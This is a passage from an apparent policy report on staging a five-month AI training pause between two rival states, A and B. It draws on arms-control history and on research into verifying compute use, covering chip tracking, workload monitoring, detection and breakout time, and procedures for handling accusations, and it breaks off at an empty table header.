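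The United States then refused to finish taking North Korea off the list until it accepted a plan for checking its declaration. North Korea replied that the agreements did not require this yet, and in August it stopped disabling the site. In October the United States took it off the list, relying on partly verbal understandings about inspection. In December North Korea refused to put the right to take samples in writing, and the six countries have not held another round of talks since.

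The parties had chosen the disabling work so that North Korea would need about a year to reverse it. The United States could put North Korea back on the list of state sponsors of terrorism, as it did in 2017, but could not get the oil back. In 2008, the United States could reasonably object that a declaration nobody can check is worth little, and North Korea could reasonably reply that the agreements had not made checking part of that step. The action-for-action rule required each side to match the other's acts but did not define when an act was complete.

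### The staged exchanges with Iran

Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in November 2013, and it took effect on 20 January 2014. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent and began diluting or converting its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent, which is much closer to bomb grade. It also stopped installing centrifuges and allowed daily inspections at its enrichment sites. The six powers suspended some sanctions and released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen money in eight instalments over six months. Iran received one instalment after inspectors confirmed that half of the dilution was done, and another after they confirmed the rest.

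The sequence was well designed. Iran could have resumed enrichment to 20 percent fairly quickly, and the powers could have restored the suspended sanctions, though they could not have recovered the money already released. Both sides also had plenty left to exchange, because the main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place and most of Iran's centrifuges stayed installed. When the negotiators missed their deadlines, they extended the interim terms and continued the payments until they reached the full agreement in July 2015.

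Under the full agreement, Iran did most of its physical work first. It shipped about 11 tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia, removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. On 16 January 2016 inspectors confirmed this work, and the United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions the same day.

The exchange went to plan, but the United States could reverse its part much faster than Iran could. Iran needed years to replace what it had given up, while an American president could restore sanctions with a signature. Trump did so in May 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed them in stages. American critics also objected to the order, because important limits on Iran would expire after 10 or 15 years. In terms of the ten-step calculation,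 both sides completed the steps, but the final 1 did not hold. After January 2016, the new administration in Washington saw little benefit in continuing, and Iran had no quick way to penalize the United States for leaving.

### A step plan for A and B

The plan below assumes that A and B already have an incident channel and want a five-month pause. It divides the pause into steps of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1.5, and 0.5 months. A pays B partly in rented computing power, which A can cut off. The joint technical body must provide written proof of each step before the next can begin, and the two governments agree on what will count as proof before the first step.

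| Step | A's act | B's act | Proof required | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tells B about a past AI incident that B had probably missed | Does the same, and has B2 hold back open models above an agreed level | Each side's network records match the account, and B2 publishes no such model for a month | The channel continues, and B2 is free to publish again |
| 2 | Stops its largest training runs for half a month | Stops at the same hour | Visits to listed data centres | Both may restart within a day |
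| 3 | Pauses for one month, and puts licences for three months of rented computing power in escrow | Pauses for one month | Evaluators inside all five developers confirm the pause, and the escrow holder then releases the licences | The licences return to A, and the evaluators leave |
| 4 | Pauses for one and a half months, and puts six more months of licences in escrow | Pauses for one and a half months | As in step 3, plus records of how much computing power each developer used | A cancels any unused rental, and both may restart |
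| 5 | Pauses for one and a half months, and puts three more months of licences in escrow | Pauses for one and a half months | As in step 4 | As in step 4 |
| 6 | Pauses for half a month, and agrees to renew the rental every three months | Pauses for half a month, and agrees to keep the evaluators and B2's limit in place | As in step 4, then a new report before each renewal | Either side may leave with 60 days' notice, which ends the rental and the evaluators' access |

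If B cheated throughout step 4 and the technical body caught it only at the end, A's lead would fall from eight months to six and a half. If A cheated instead, its lead would rise to nine and a half months. Each side could survive the other's cheating. These figures assume that the check at the end of each step works. If the checks failed repeatedly, B could cheat for the whole five months.

Between steps, the technical body may need a few days to finish its report. Both sides should stay paused for up to a week while they wait, and then be free to restart. Without this time limit, one side could keep the other paused indefinitely by arguing over the report's wording.

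Each government should also promise to warn the other before introducing new measures against the other's AI industry during a step. The Macau bank case shows how one ministry can disrupt an exchange that another has arranged, and the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit.

The plan still has some value if it ends early for political reasons. Suppose that after an election, A's legislature will accept a pause of at most three months. The two sides will have paused for three months by the end of step 4, so they can stop there without either breaking a commitment. B would have opened its labs for a shorter pause than the four months it wanted, which is why the plan releases nine of the twelve months of rented computing power by then. The notice rule in step 6 should apply here too, so that B gets some use from the rental before A can end it.

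## Bringing in verification by stages

Neither A nor B will let the other's engineers into every lab to read whatever they like, even though this could prove that both were keeping to the step plan. A government that refuses such access isn't necessarily planning to cheat.

### How proof of compliance can help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states rarely agree to limit arms because inspections would show a rival more than whether they are complying. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain the rarity, since arming is expensive and a state can show that it is keeping to a limit by letting its rival inspect. A deal needs enough openness to make cheating risky, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no amount of openness meets both conditions.

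Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction prolonged suspicion and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed the weaknesses of its forces, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was complying. The powers did limit large warships, which their spies could count without permission.

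In the paper's model, the two sides could always find a deal if checks revealed nothing of military use, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the victim would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one. Designers of checks should therefore work as hard on reducing what the checks reveal as on improving what they catch. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

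A and B have several kinds of secrets to protect. Large data centres are visible from space, but an inspector inside one would also learn the layout of its power and cooling, which would help a saboteur, and might learn which military agencies use it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment for this reason. Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are more sensitive, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Training methods may be the hardest to protect, because a skilled inspector could remember the main ideas.

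How much a check exposes depends on what the parties have promised. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off without learning anything about AI. If A promises to train at half speed, inspectors need to know what A is training and how quickly it is improving, which is close to what A most wants to hide. The five-month pause falls in between. Developers would stop training but would want to keep serving customers with the same chips, so someone would have to tell the two activities apart.

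The same inspection can also be more dangerous for one side than the other. Coe and Vaynman expect openness to be less dangerous for a state with a free press and sites owned by civilian companies than for one whose government runs the sites and conceals much else. If B is the more closed state, it may have good reason to object to inspections even when the terms are the same for both sides.

### A ladder of checks

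A and B can begin with checks that reveal little and add more intrusive ones as the steps become riskier. The set-up times below are rough estimates.

| Rung | Claim it can test | Secrets it exposes | Set-up time | What the parties must agree first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | None alone, but later checks can contradict them | Locations and total computing power | Weeks | Which chips count, and how large a site must be to go on the list |
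| Exchange of baseline data | Whether the lists match sales records, electricity use and each side's own intelligence | Number of chips at each site and its normal workload | One to three months | Units, a cut-off date and a way to correct honest mistakes |
| Remote or third-party checks | Whether large sites are missing from the list, and whether listed ones are growing | Little from satellites, more from electricity records | None for satellites, months for shared records | Who holds the records, and a promise not to interfere with satellites |
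| On-site inspection | Whether the listed chips are there, and whether a site is switched off | Layout, security arrangements and possibly customers | Months | Notice, number of visits, closed rooms and who inspects |
| Continuous monitoring | Whether running chips do only the declared work | Patterns of use, and training methods if the equipment leaks | One year to several | Who builds the equipment, and exactly what information may leave it |

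A declaration does not expose cheating by itself, but it makes later evidence easier to use. If A photographs a large data centre that B left off its list, A does not have to prove what B is doing inside, because the omission is already a violation.

American and Soviet negotiators combined most of these rungs in the 1987 treaty that banned their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The two governments exchanged lists of missiles and sites, inspected the sites within about three months of the treaty taking effect, and later made short-notice visits. For 13 years, each also had the right to keep inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories to examine what came out, without touring the production lines. Coe and Vaynman count the treaty among the rare cases in which both sides came to see the danger from inspections as fairly mild.

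The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, also starts with declarations, then adds seals and cameras, and then inspections. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines each of the agency's tools to see which could guide AI verification. The comparison is limited because inspectors can weigh uranium, whereas the same AI chip can switch between permitted and forbidden work from one minute to the next.

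### Finding the chips

Yonadav Shavit set out much of the basic design for AI verification in the 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check a sample of chips to see whether the snapshots matched a reported run. Governments would also track chips from the factory to stop anyone from secretly collecting a large number.

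*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions: whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether its known data centres did anything else, and whether it has hidden data centres. A developer that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these inspectors are worst at checking, so excellent sensors in known data centres help little if hidden ones are easy to run.

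Chip inventories help answer the last question. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only about 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for.

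New chips are easier to track because only a few companies are involved in making them. A Dutch company makes the machines that print advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and one Taiwanese company manufactures and packages nearly all of the chips. But a register that relied on these companies could miss many of the chips that China's own industry makes.

Satellites can find large data centres without the owner's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a building of its size. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts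 in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

That 10,000-chip limit comes from a single study of public data, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide sites. If a state is hiding them, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Electricity records could provide another clue, but power companies would have to share them, and a steady 10-megawatt load could also belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a chemical plant.

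### Checking what known chips are doing

During the pause, A and B need to know whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers, which satellite images cannot show. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to find out on a single Nvidia H200 chip by clamping a probe to its power supply and recording 23.4 hours of electric current. A program built only from recordings of permitted work (answering requests and sitting idle) flagged anything different. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

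These results are impressive, but they come from a small experiment with a model of only 168 million parameters, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. The method also depends on a recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out a permitted task, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, so inspectors at least know something is wrong. But if the recording is contaminated, the monitor may miss training without any sign of trouble, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely. They would then have to run a known training job to check that the alarm goes off, though this test would not reveal every fault. With 10,000 chips, the same false-alarm rate would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would probably have to look for a pattern across many chips.

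Network monitoring looks instead at what enters and leaves the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world:

1. The gateway calculates a hash of all the data that passes through. A hash is a short string that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data.
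2. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the developer keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the developer sends the matching data to a guarded facility.
4. Computers there check whether the data matches the hashes and the declared work, and they report only the result.

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record, however many records there are. Optical splitters let the developer see everything that goes to the inspectors, so neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving through the cables. It wouldn't stop the training itself, and somebody would still have to guard the building. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of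 engineers for a few months.

The computers in the guarded facility would check the declared work by redoing samples of it. This is difficult because an AI model can give different answers to the same request even when nobody is cheating, partly due to tiny rounding differences. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that fixes the model's random choices beforehand and compares its output with that of a trusted copy. Within 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), the test could distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself almost perfectly. The code is freely available.

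Checking training this way exposes more. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a procedure in which signed records link each model update to the previous one, so that a checker can choose some updates and recompute them. *ReplayAudit* (2026) re-runs selected parts of a declared fine-tuning job, but the auditor sees the model's state at those points. A company might accept that from an auditor it hired, but A is unlikely to accept it from B. More work is needed on a version that keeps the model private.

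Sealed checking devices are meant to solve this problem. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the rivals would build and guard together. The developer would send in its encrypted model and records, the inspectors would send in their tests, and neither would see what the other had sent. Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which does something similar inside the chip. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the existing versions, so a pilot between cooperating organisations is weak evidence of how the feature would hold up against a rival's intelligence service.

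### Asking the people who work there

Whistleblower and interview programmes need no new equipment. A large secret training run would involve many engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues think these programmes are nearly ready to use, but that their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement rest on these programmes alone.

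Iraq's biological weapons programme shows how much one insider can reveal, and how much luck it takes for one to come forward. Iraq hid most of the programme from inspectors for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. A and B could make insiders more likely to come forward by giving employees a confidential way to contact the joint technical body, and by promising that inspectors could interview them without a manager present. This would probably work better in whichever state has the stronger courts and press, because a clause in an agreement won't make an engineer who fears for their family feel safe.

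### What A and B could use now

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They thought devices outside the chips might need only several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness, lists those a treaty would need most as still at the research stage. These include meters built into chips, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches.

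The first three steps of the plan for A and B need only network records, site visits and embedded evaluators, all of which already exist. Step 4 also requires checking each developer's records of computing power against the chips, and the equipment to do that at full scale does not seem to be ready. If it is late, A and B could move some of the serving work elsewhere and switch off the largest training sites. Switching them off would be expensive, but inspectors could check it with an electricity meter.

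The United States and China have hardly begun to bring in verification by stages. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that their communication about AI incidents has so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting would be especially hard to check. Harack and colleagues think that even after five years' work, states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent, because militaries will not let inspectors examine the weapons. TechRadar notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Until they do, inspectors would have no definite standard to check against.

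### Detection time and breakout time

Detection time is how long a violation runs before the other side learns of it. Suppose A has one check with a 20 percent chance of catching a violation by B each month. The chance that it misses the violation for six months is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent, so A has a 74 percent chance of finding it in that time. If A adds an independent check with a 30 percent monthly chance, the probability that both miss in a given month is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The probability that both miss for six months is 0.56⁶, or 3 percent, so A's chance of finding the violation rises to 97 percent. The average detection time falls from five months to a little over two.

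This improvement depends on the checks being independent. If the 30 percent check catches everything the other one would, the pair has only an 88 percent chance of finding the violation within six months. Satellite images and electricity records probably overlap a good deal, because a small site can escape both. Satellites and whistleblowers should overlap less. B can also choose where to cheat. If it uses a hidden site where all the checks together have a 5 percent chance of catching the violation each month, A has only a 26 percent chance of finding it within six months.

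Breakout time is how long a violator needs to turn cheating into an advantage that cannot be undone. Suppose a lead of 12 months would be decisive. A is already eight months ahead, so it would need only four months of secret training if B made no progress in that time. B would need 20 months, eight to catch up and 12 to build a decisive lead. The 20 percent check would catch B within 20 months 99 percent of the time, but it would catch A within four months only 59 percent of the time. Using both checks would raise that figure to 90 percent. B therefore needs to monitor A more closely than A needs to monitor B. If B takes a month to restart its training, the checks must catch A within three months, which together they would do 82 percent of the time.

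The IAEA also bases its detection targets on how quickly a state could make a weapon. It aims to detect a diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

Faster AI progress shortens breakout time. If secret training moved twice as fast, A would need two months instead of four, and the two checks would have only a 69 percent chance of catching it in time. Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much better the checks would then have to be. Suppose the deal is worth at most 10 points to B, successful cheating would gain it 45, and cheating has a 5 percent chance of succeeding each month. If we ignore the cost of cheating and any preference for earlier rewards, a month of cheating is worth 0.05 × 45 = 2.25 points. B loses the 10 points if the cheating succeeds, since everyone will then notice, or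 if a check catches it first. If the monthly chance of detection is *q*, the expected loss is 10 × (0.05 + 0.95*q*), which outweighs the gain once *q* exceeds about 18 percent.

| Monthly chance that cheating succeeds | Monthly chance of detection needed | Checks that are good enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 18 percent | The 20 percent check alone |
| 10 percent | 39 percent | Both checks, which together reach 44 percent |
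| 15 percent | 62 percent | Neither, even together |

Progress in AI can also lengthen detection time. As developers learn to train models with less computing power, a violation needs fewer chips and fits in a smaller building. Suppose the number of chips needed falls by two thirds each year. A violation that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three, few enough to fit in a site that satellites can't reliably find. AI might help inspectors search images and records, but small buildings would still be harder to spot than large ones. Baker and colleagues conclude that monitoring chips probably can't prevent violations forever. Verification could still give states time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

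### Technical work before political agreement

Engineers can start on many of these problems before their governments agree on anything. In July 1958, scientists from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. By late August they had agreed on a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships, which they thought could identify most explosions down to about five kilotons. If the readings could have come from either an explosion or an earthquake, inspectors would visit the site. The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban and suspend American tests, and talks opened in October.

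The scientific agreement soon broke down. Data from new American underground tests suggested that earthquakes and explosions were harder to tell apart than the experts had assumed, and in January 1959 Washington asked to revise the figures. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were looking for a way out. By 1963, the two sides had still not settled how to police underground tests. The experts had quickly produced a shared starting point, but their governments had not agreed on what to do if the science changed.

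In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of seismic experts to design a worldwide exchange of earthquake data, 18 years before the conference began to negotiate a complete nuclear test ban. The group ran large trials in 1984 and 1991. A third, which began in 1995, developed into the monitoring system for the 1996 test ban treaty. Although the treaty is not in force, the system has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, including a small one in 2006.

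Britain and Norway worked on a problem closer to the one AI poses. From 2007 they studied how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning how to build one. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt, and British inspectors represented a state without nuclear weapons. The following year, Norwegians practised inspecting a British site. The two countries also built prototypes of an "information barrier", a sealed device that measures an object's radiation but shows only a green or red light.

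The exercises suggested that inspectors could use seals, cameras and escorted visits to follow an object through dismantlement without seeing its design. Getting both sides to trust the radiation detector was harder. The host had to be sure that it would not leak secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that the host had not rigged it. Building the detector together from simple parts helped but did not solve the problem. A passing result also could not prove that the object was a real warhead rather than something else with similar radiation.

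Later systems compare each warhead with one that inspectors have already accepted as genuine. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) builds on earlier work that hides the warhead's design behind a mask of unknown composition. It also removes the digital electronics, so inspectors have less hardware to authenticate. Cankaya and colleagues avoided processors that both sides would have to trust, with a similar aim.

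Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study AI verification together. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a joint paper by Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify. Fist and colleagues want the United States to develop verification technology faster so that agreements with rivals become possible.

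A and B could begin with a trial that involves no secrets. They would rent a small data centre in a third country and load it with an open-weight model. Engineers from both states would build the sensors and the gateway together. The two teams would then take turns running undeclared training while the other tried to catch it, and they would publish how often the equipment failed. The governments would agree beforehand on how new results would change the rules, to avoid repeating the argument of 1959. The trial would also replace the invented 20 and 30 percent with real figures for the known data centres. A and B need those figures before they can decide how long a step may safely last.

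## Handling accusations, deadlock and exit

The trial would show A and B how often their equipment raises an alarm when nobody is cheating. Some false alarms are inevitable, so the two governments have to decide beforehand what each may do after an alarm. If the accuser may leave at once, a false alarm could end the deal even though nobody has cheated.

### How much an alarm proves

Suppose a check flags 95 percent of violations and also 2 percent of compliant cases. The probability that a flagged case is a violation then depends on how common violations are. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases, first with violations in 5 percent of them and then in 1 percent.

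| | 5 percent are violations | 1 percent are violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 500 | 100 |
| Violations flagged (95 percent) | 475 | 95 |
| Compliant cases | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Compliant cases flagged (2 percent) | 190 | 198 |
| Chance that an alarm means a violation | 475/665 = 71 percent | 95/293 = 32 percent |

Nobody knows the true share for A and B, so officials will use their own guesses. If an alarm goes off, an official in A who thinks B cheats in 5 percent of cases will conclude that B probably cheated, while a colleague who thinks the figure is 1 percent will conclude that the alarm is probably a mistake. A second, independent check with the same error rates would bring them closer together. Their estimates would rise to 99 and 96 percent if it also flagged the case, and fall to 11 and 2 percent if it cleared it.

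Waiting for the second check can make sense even for the more suspicious official. Suppose ending a sound deal would do A 10 points of harm, and three more weeks of cheating by B would do 3. If the official sees a 71 percent chance that B is cheating, the expected harm to A is 0.29 × 10 = 2.9 points from ending the deal immediately and 0.71 × 3 = 2.1 from waiting. For the official who puts the chance at 32 percent, the figures are 6.8 and 1.0. But if three weeks of cheating would do A more than about 4 points of harm, the more suspicious official would be right to want to leave at once. An inquiry therefore has to be quick, and the accuser needs some protection while it runs.

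The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If A checks 20 sites in B once a month during the five-month pause, it makes 100 checks. Even if B never cheats, the chance that none of them raises a false alarm is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 percent. A deal that ended at the first alarm would therefore have an 87 percent chance of collapsing.

### A three-week procedure

A and B could agree on this procedure before the first step:

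| Stage | Time allowed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Private query | 2 days | The accuser names the site, the date and what the check recorded, and says what evidence would settle the matter |
| Reply | 3 days | The accused side explains and sends records, and silence moves the case to the next stage |
| Technical inquiry | 10 days | The joint technical body uses a different kind of check, then reports that it has explained the alarm, confirmed a violation or failed to settle the question |
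| Graded response | 2 days | The injured side chooses from a list that both governments have already accepted |
| Political decision | 4 days | The leaders decide whether to continue, change or end the deal |

Most cases should stop at the second or third stage. If a sensor was faulty, the technical body repairs it, and if a rule was unclear, the two sides rewrite it. The response to a small violation might be extra visits for three months. For a larger one, the injured side could hold back the next payment and train for as long as the violator did. If A had trained in secret for two weeks, B could train for two weeks while A stayed paused, which would bring the lead back to eight months. A side that blocks the inquiry should face the same response as one that committed a large violation, because otherwise a violator would always block it.

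The procedure takes time that B may not have. In the earlier example, B's two checks had an 82 percent chance of catching secret training by A in time for B to restart its own. If the procedure takes three weeks, that chance falls to 74 percent. B can recover the loss if the rules let it begin preparations to restart on the day of the query, as long as it doesn't begin training. An inquiry still open when a step ends delays the next step, but the one-week limit on staying paused should still apply.

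### What the Standing Consultative Commission could settle

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to handle such disputes, alongside SALT I, their first agreements to limit nuclear arms. These included the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and an agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. The commission had a commissioner and staff from each side and met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. It could not impose penalties, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

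A State Department report in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union resolved a dispute over silos. In 1973 the United States found that the Soviets were building silos of a new design, which would have violated the SALT I freeze if they were for long-range missiles. The Soviets replied that they were control posts for launching missiles from other silos. American intelligence gradually came to accept this, and Washington closed the case in early 1977. If Washington had treated the first sighting as proof of a violation and abandoned the agreement, it would have done so over a false alarm.

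The commission also dealt with a real breach. In 1976 the Soviet Union was late in dismantling 41 old launchers. It admitted this before the Americans raised it, and agreed to send no more new missile submarines on sea trials until it had caught up. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner at the time, told the senators that this was the only violation he knew of. The Americans made concessions too. They used large shelters to keep the weather off their silos during construction, and the Soviets complained that these blocked their satellites' view. The Americans cut the size of the shelters by almost half and then stopped using them.

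Graybeal thought privacy had helped because the two sides could discuss an ambiguous case before outsiders declared it a violation. He advised raising doubts as soon as the facts were clear and settling each complaint separately instead of making one depend on another. But privacy was never complete. Before a special session in early 1975, American publications ran stories about the supposed violations on the agenda, and the Soviets protested.

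### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty required each side to put new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, so that they could not guide a defence of the whole country. In the early 1980s the United States saw the Soviet Union building one far inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, report that the Americans raised the issue in the commission in 1983. The Soviets said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. They also accused the United States of breaking the same rule with radars in Greenland and Britain.

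The technical inquiry went fairly well. Three members of Congress visited the site in 1987 and largely agreed that the radar could not direct a missile defence, but confirmed that its position and direction broke the treaty. In the commission, the Soviet side had to concede that the radar would be poor at tracking objects in space. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, by the treaty review of August 1988 the Soviet official Viktor Karpov was privately admitting that the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to restrict its beam and let Americans inspect the result.

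By then the two sides were arguing mainly about what the Soviet Union had to do. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* shows that the American delegation had instructions to state its position but not to negotiate. The review ended with Washington saying that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to keep to the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, the newspaper reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That promise would have restricted President Reagan's plan for a national missile defence.

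In September 1989 Gorbachev promised to take the radar down without conditions. His foreign minister called the radar "a clear violation" the next month, and dismantling began in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). Podvig and Woolf think Gorbachev gave way because he wanted a treaty on long-range weapons, and the Americans said the Senate would not approve one while the radar stood. The commission had given both sides a common understanding of the facts but could not make the Soviet Union want to comply.

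Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under Reagan, was more critical. He said the commission was a technical forum for ambiguities when the real problem was violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Perle was right that the commission could not punish anyone, but the administration also gave it little chance to succeed. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that Washington downplayed the commission between 1981 and 1985, and that public charges of cheating made its work harder.

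The superpowers could argue about the radar for six years because it made little military difference, but A and B could not argue for that long. They would also need to give each other better information than the United States gave Russia in a later dispute, when it said a Russian missile broke the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Podvig and Woolf write that the United States first complained in 2013 but did not publicly identify the missile until late 2017. The treaty's own commission did not meet on the matter until late 2016. Russia could keep saying it did not know what the Americans meant, and the treaty ended in 2019. Russia may not have wanted to save it anyway, but the vague accusation made denial easy. The private query described above therefore has to name the site and the date.

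In the missile case, the Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit a violation before the two sides could work out a remedy. A diplomat quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* had earlier complained that the Krasnoyarsk radar had become a matter of "face". A and B should let a side correct a violation without admitting it, provided the technical body can confirm the correction. The facts would still be on record if the violation happened again.

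### Snapback in the Iran agreement

A graded response is no use if the violator can block it. The powers that negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran created a procedure called snapback because they worried that, once the Security Council had lifted UN sanctions, Russia or China could veto any attempt to bring them back.

Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains how the 2015 Iran nuclear deal handled accusations against Iran. A party that thought Iran was in "significant non-performance" could take the complaint to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to resolve it. Any of the six powers could then notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them.

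In January 2020, Britain, France and Germany opened the complaint procedure over Iran's breaches, which had followed the American withdrawal from the agreement in 2018. They then suspended the procedure, hoping to save the deal. When the United States tried to trigger snapback that August, most of the Council replied that the United States had stopped being a participant when it withdrew.

They triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. By then, they said, Iran had more than 40 times as much enriched uranium as the agreement allowed, and inspectors had lost access to its nuclear sites since the Israeli and American air strikes in June. The United States had returned to its "maximum pressure" policy that year, even as it restarted talks with Iran. The three governments had offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States,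 but there was no extension. On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

Russia and China say the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran was illegal. According to the American account in the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, they have prevented the Council from appointing a chair for the committee that oversees the sanctions. In September 2026, a day after the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, they opposed an effort to revive the committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later they vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the expert panel that was supposed to monitor the sanctions. The Council had never approved any members for the panel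 (The Siasat Daily, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*). Snapback avoided a veto on restoring the sanctions, but they still depend on other decisions that Russia and China can block.

Snapback probably steadied the agreement at the start, since it made lifting the sanctions less risky for the Western powers. It helped much less once the deal was in trouble. It worked only against Iran, so Iran could answer the American withdrawal only by breaking the limits itself. It also brought back all the UN sanctions or none, which made it a poor answer to small violations. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* that the Europeans had to use the power before 18 October 2025 or lose it, at a time when Iran no longer saw the United States as a credible negotiating partner.

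A and B can adopt the reversed vote and avoid most of these faults. Their plan already requires a new report before each renewal of the rented computing power, so B cannot keep it by blocking a decision. B should have an equivalent remedy, such as the right to suspend the evaluators' access to its own labs if A breaks its promises. Both remedies should be applied in small steps, and neither should expire.

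### Notice periods, fixed terms and reviews

Any agreement between A and B needs a legal way out, because a government that cannot leave openly may cheat instead. Earlier agreements handled withdrawal in different ways.

| Agreement | How long it was to last | Notice needed to leave | Regular review |
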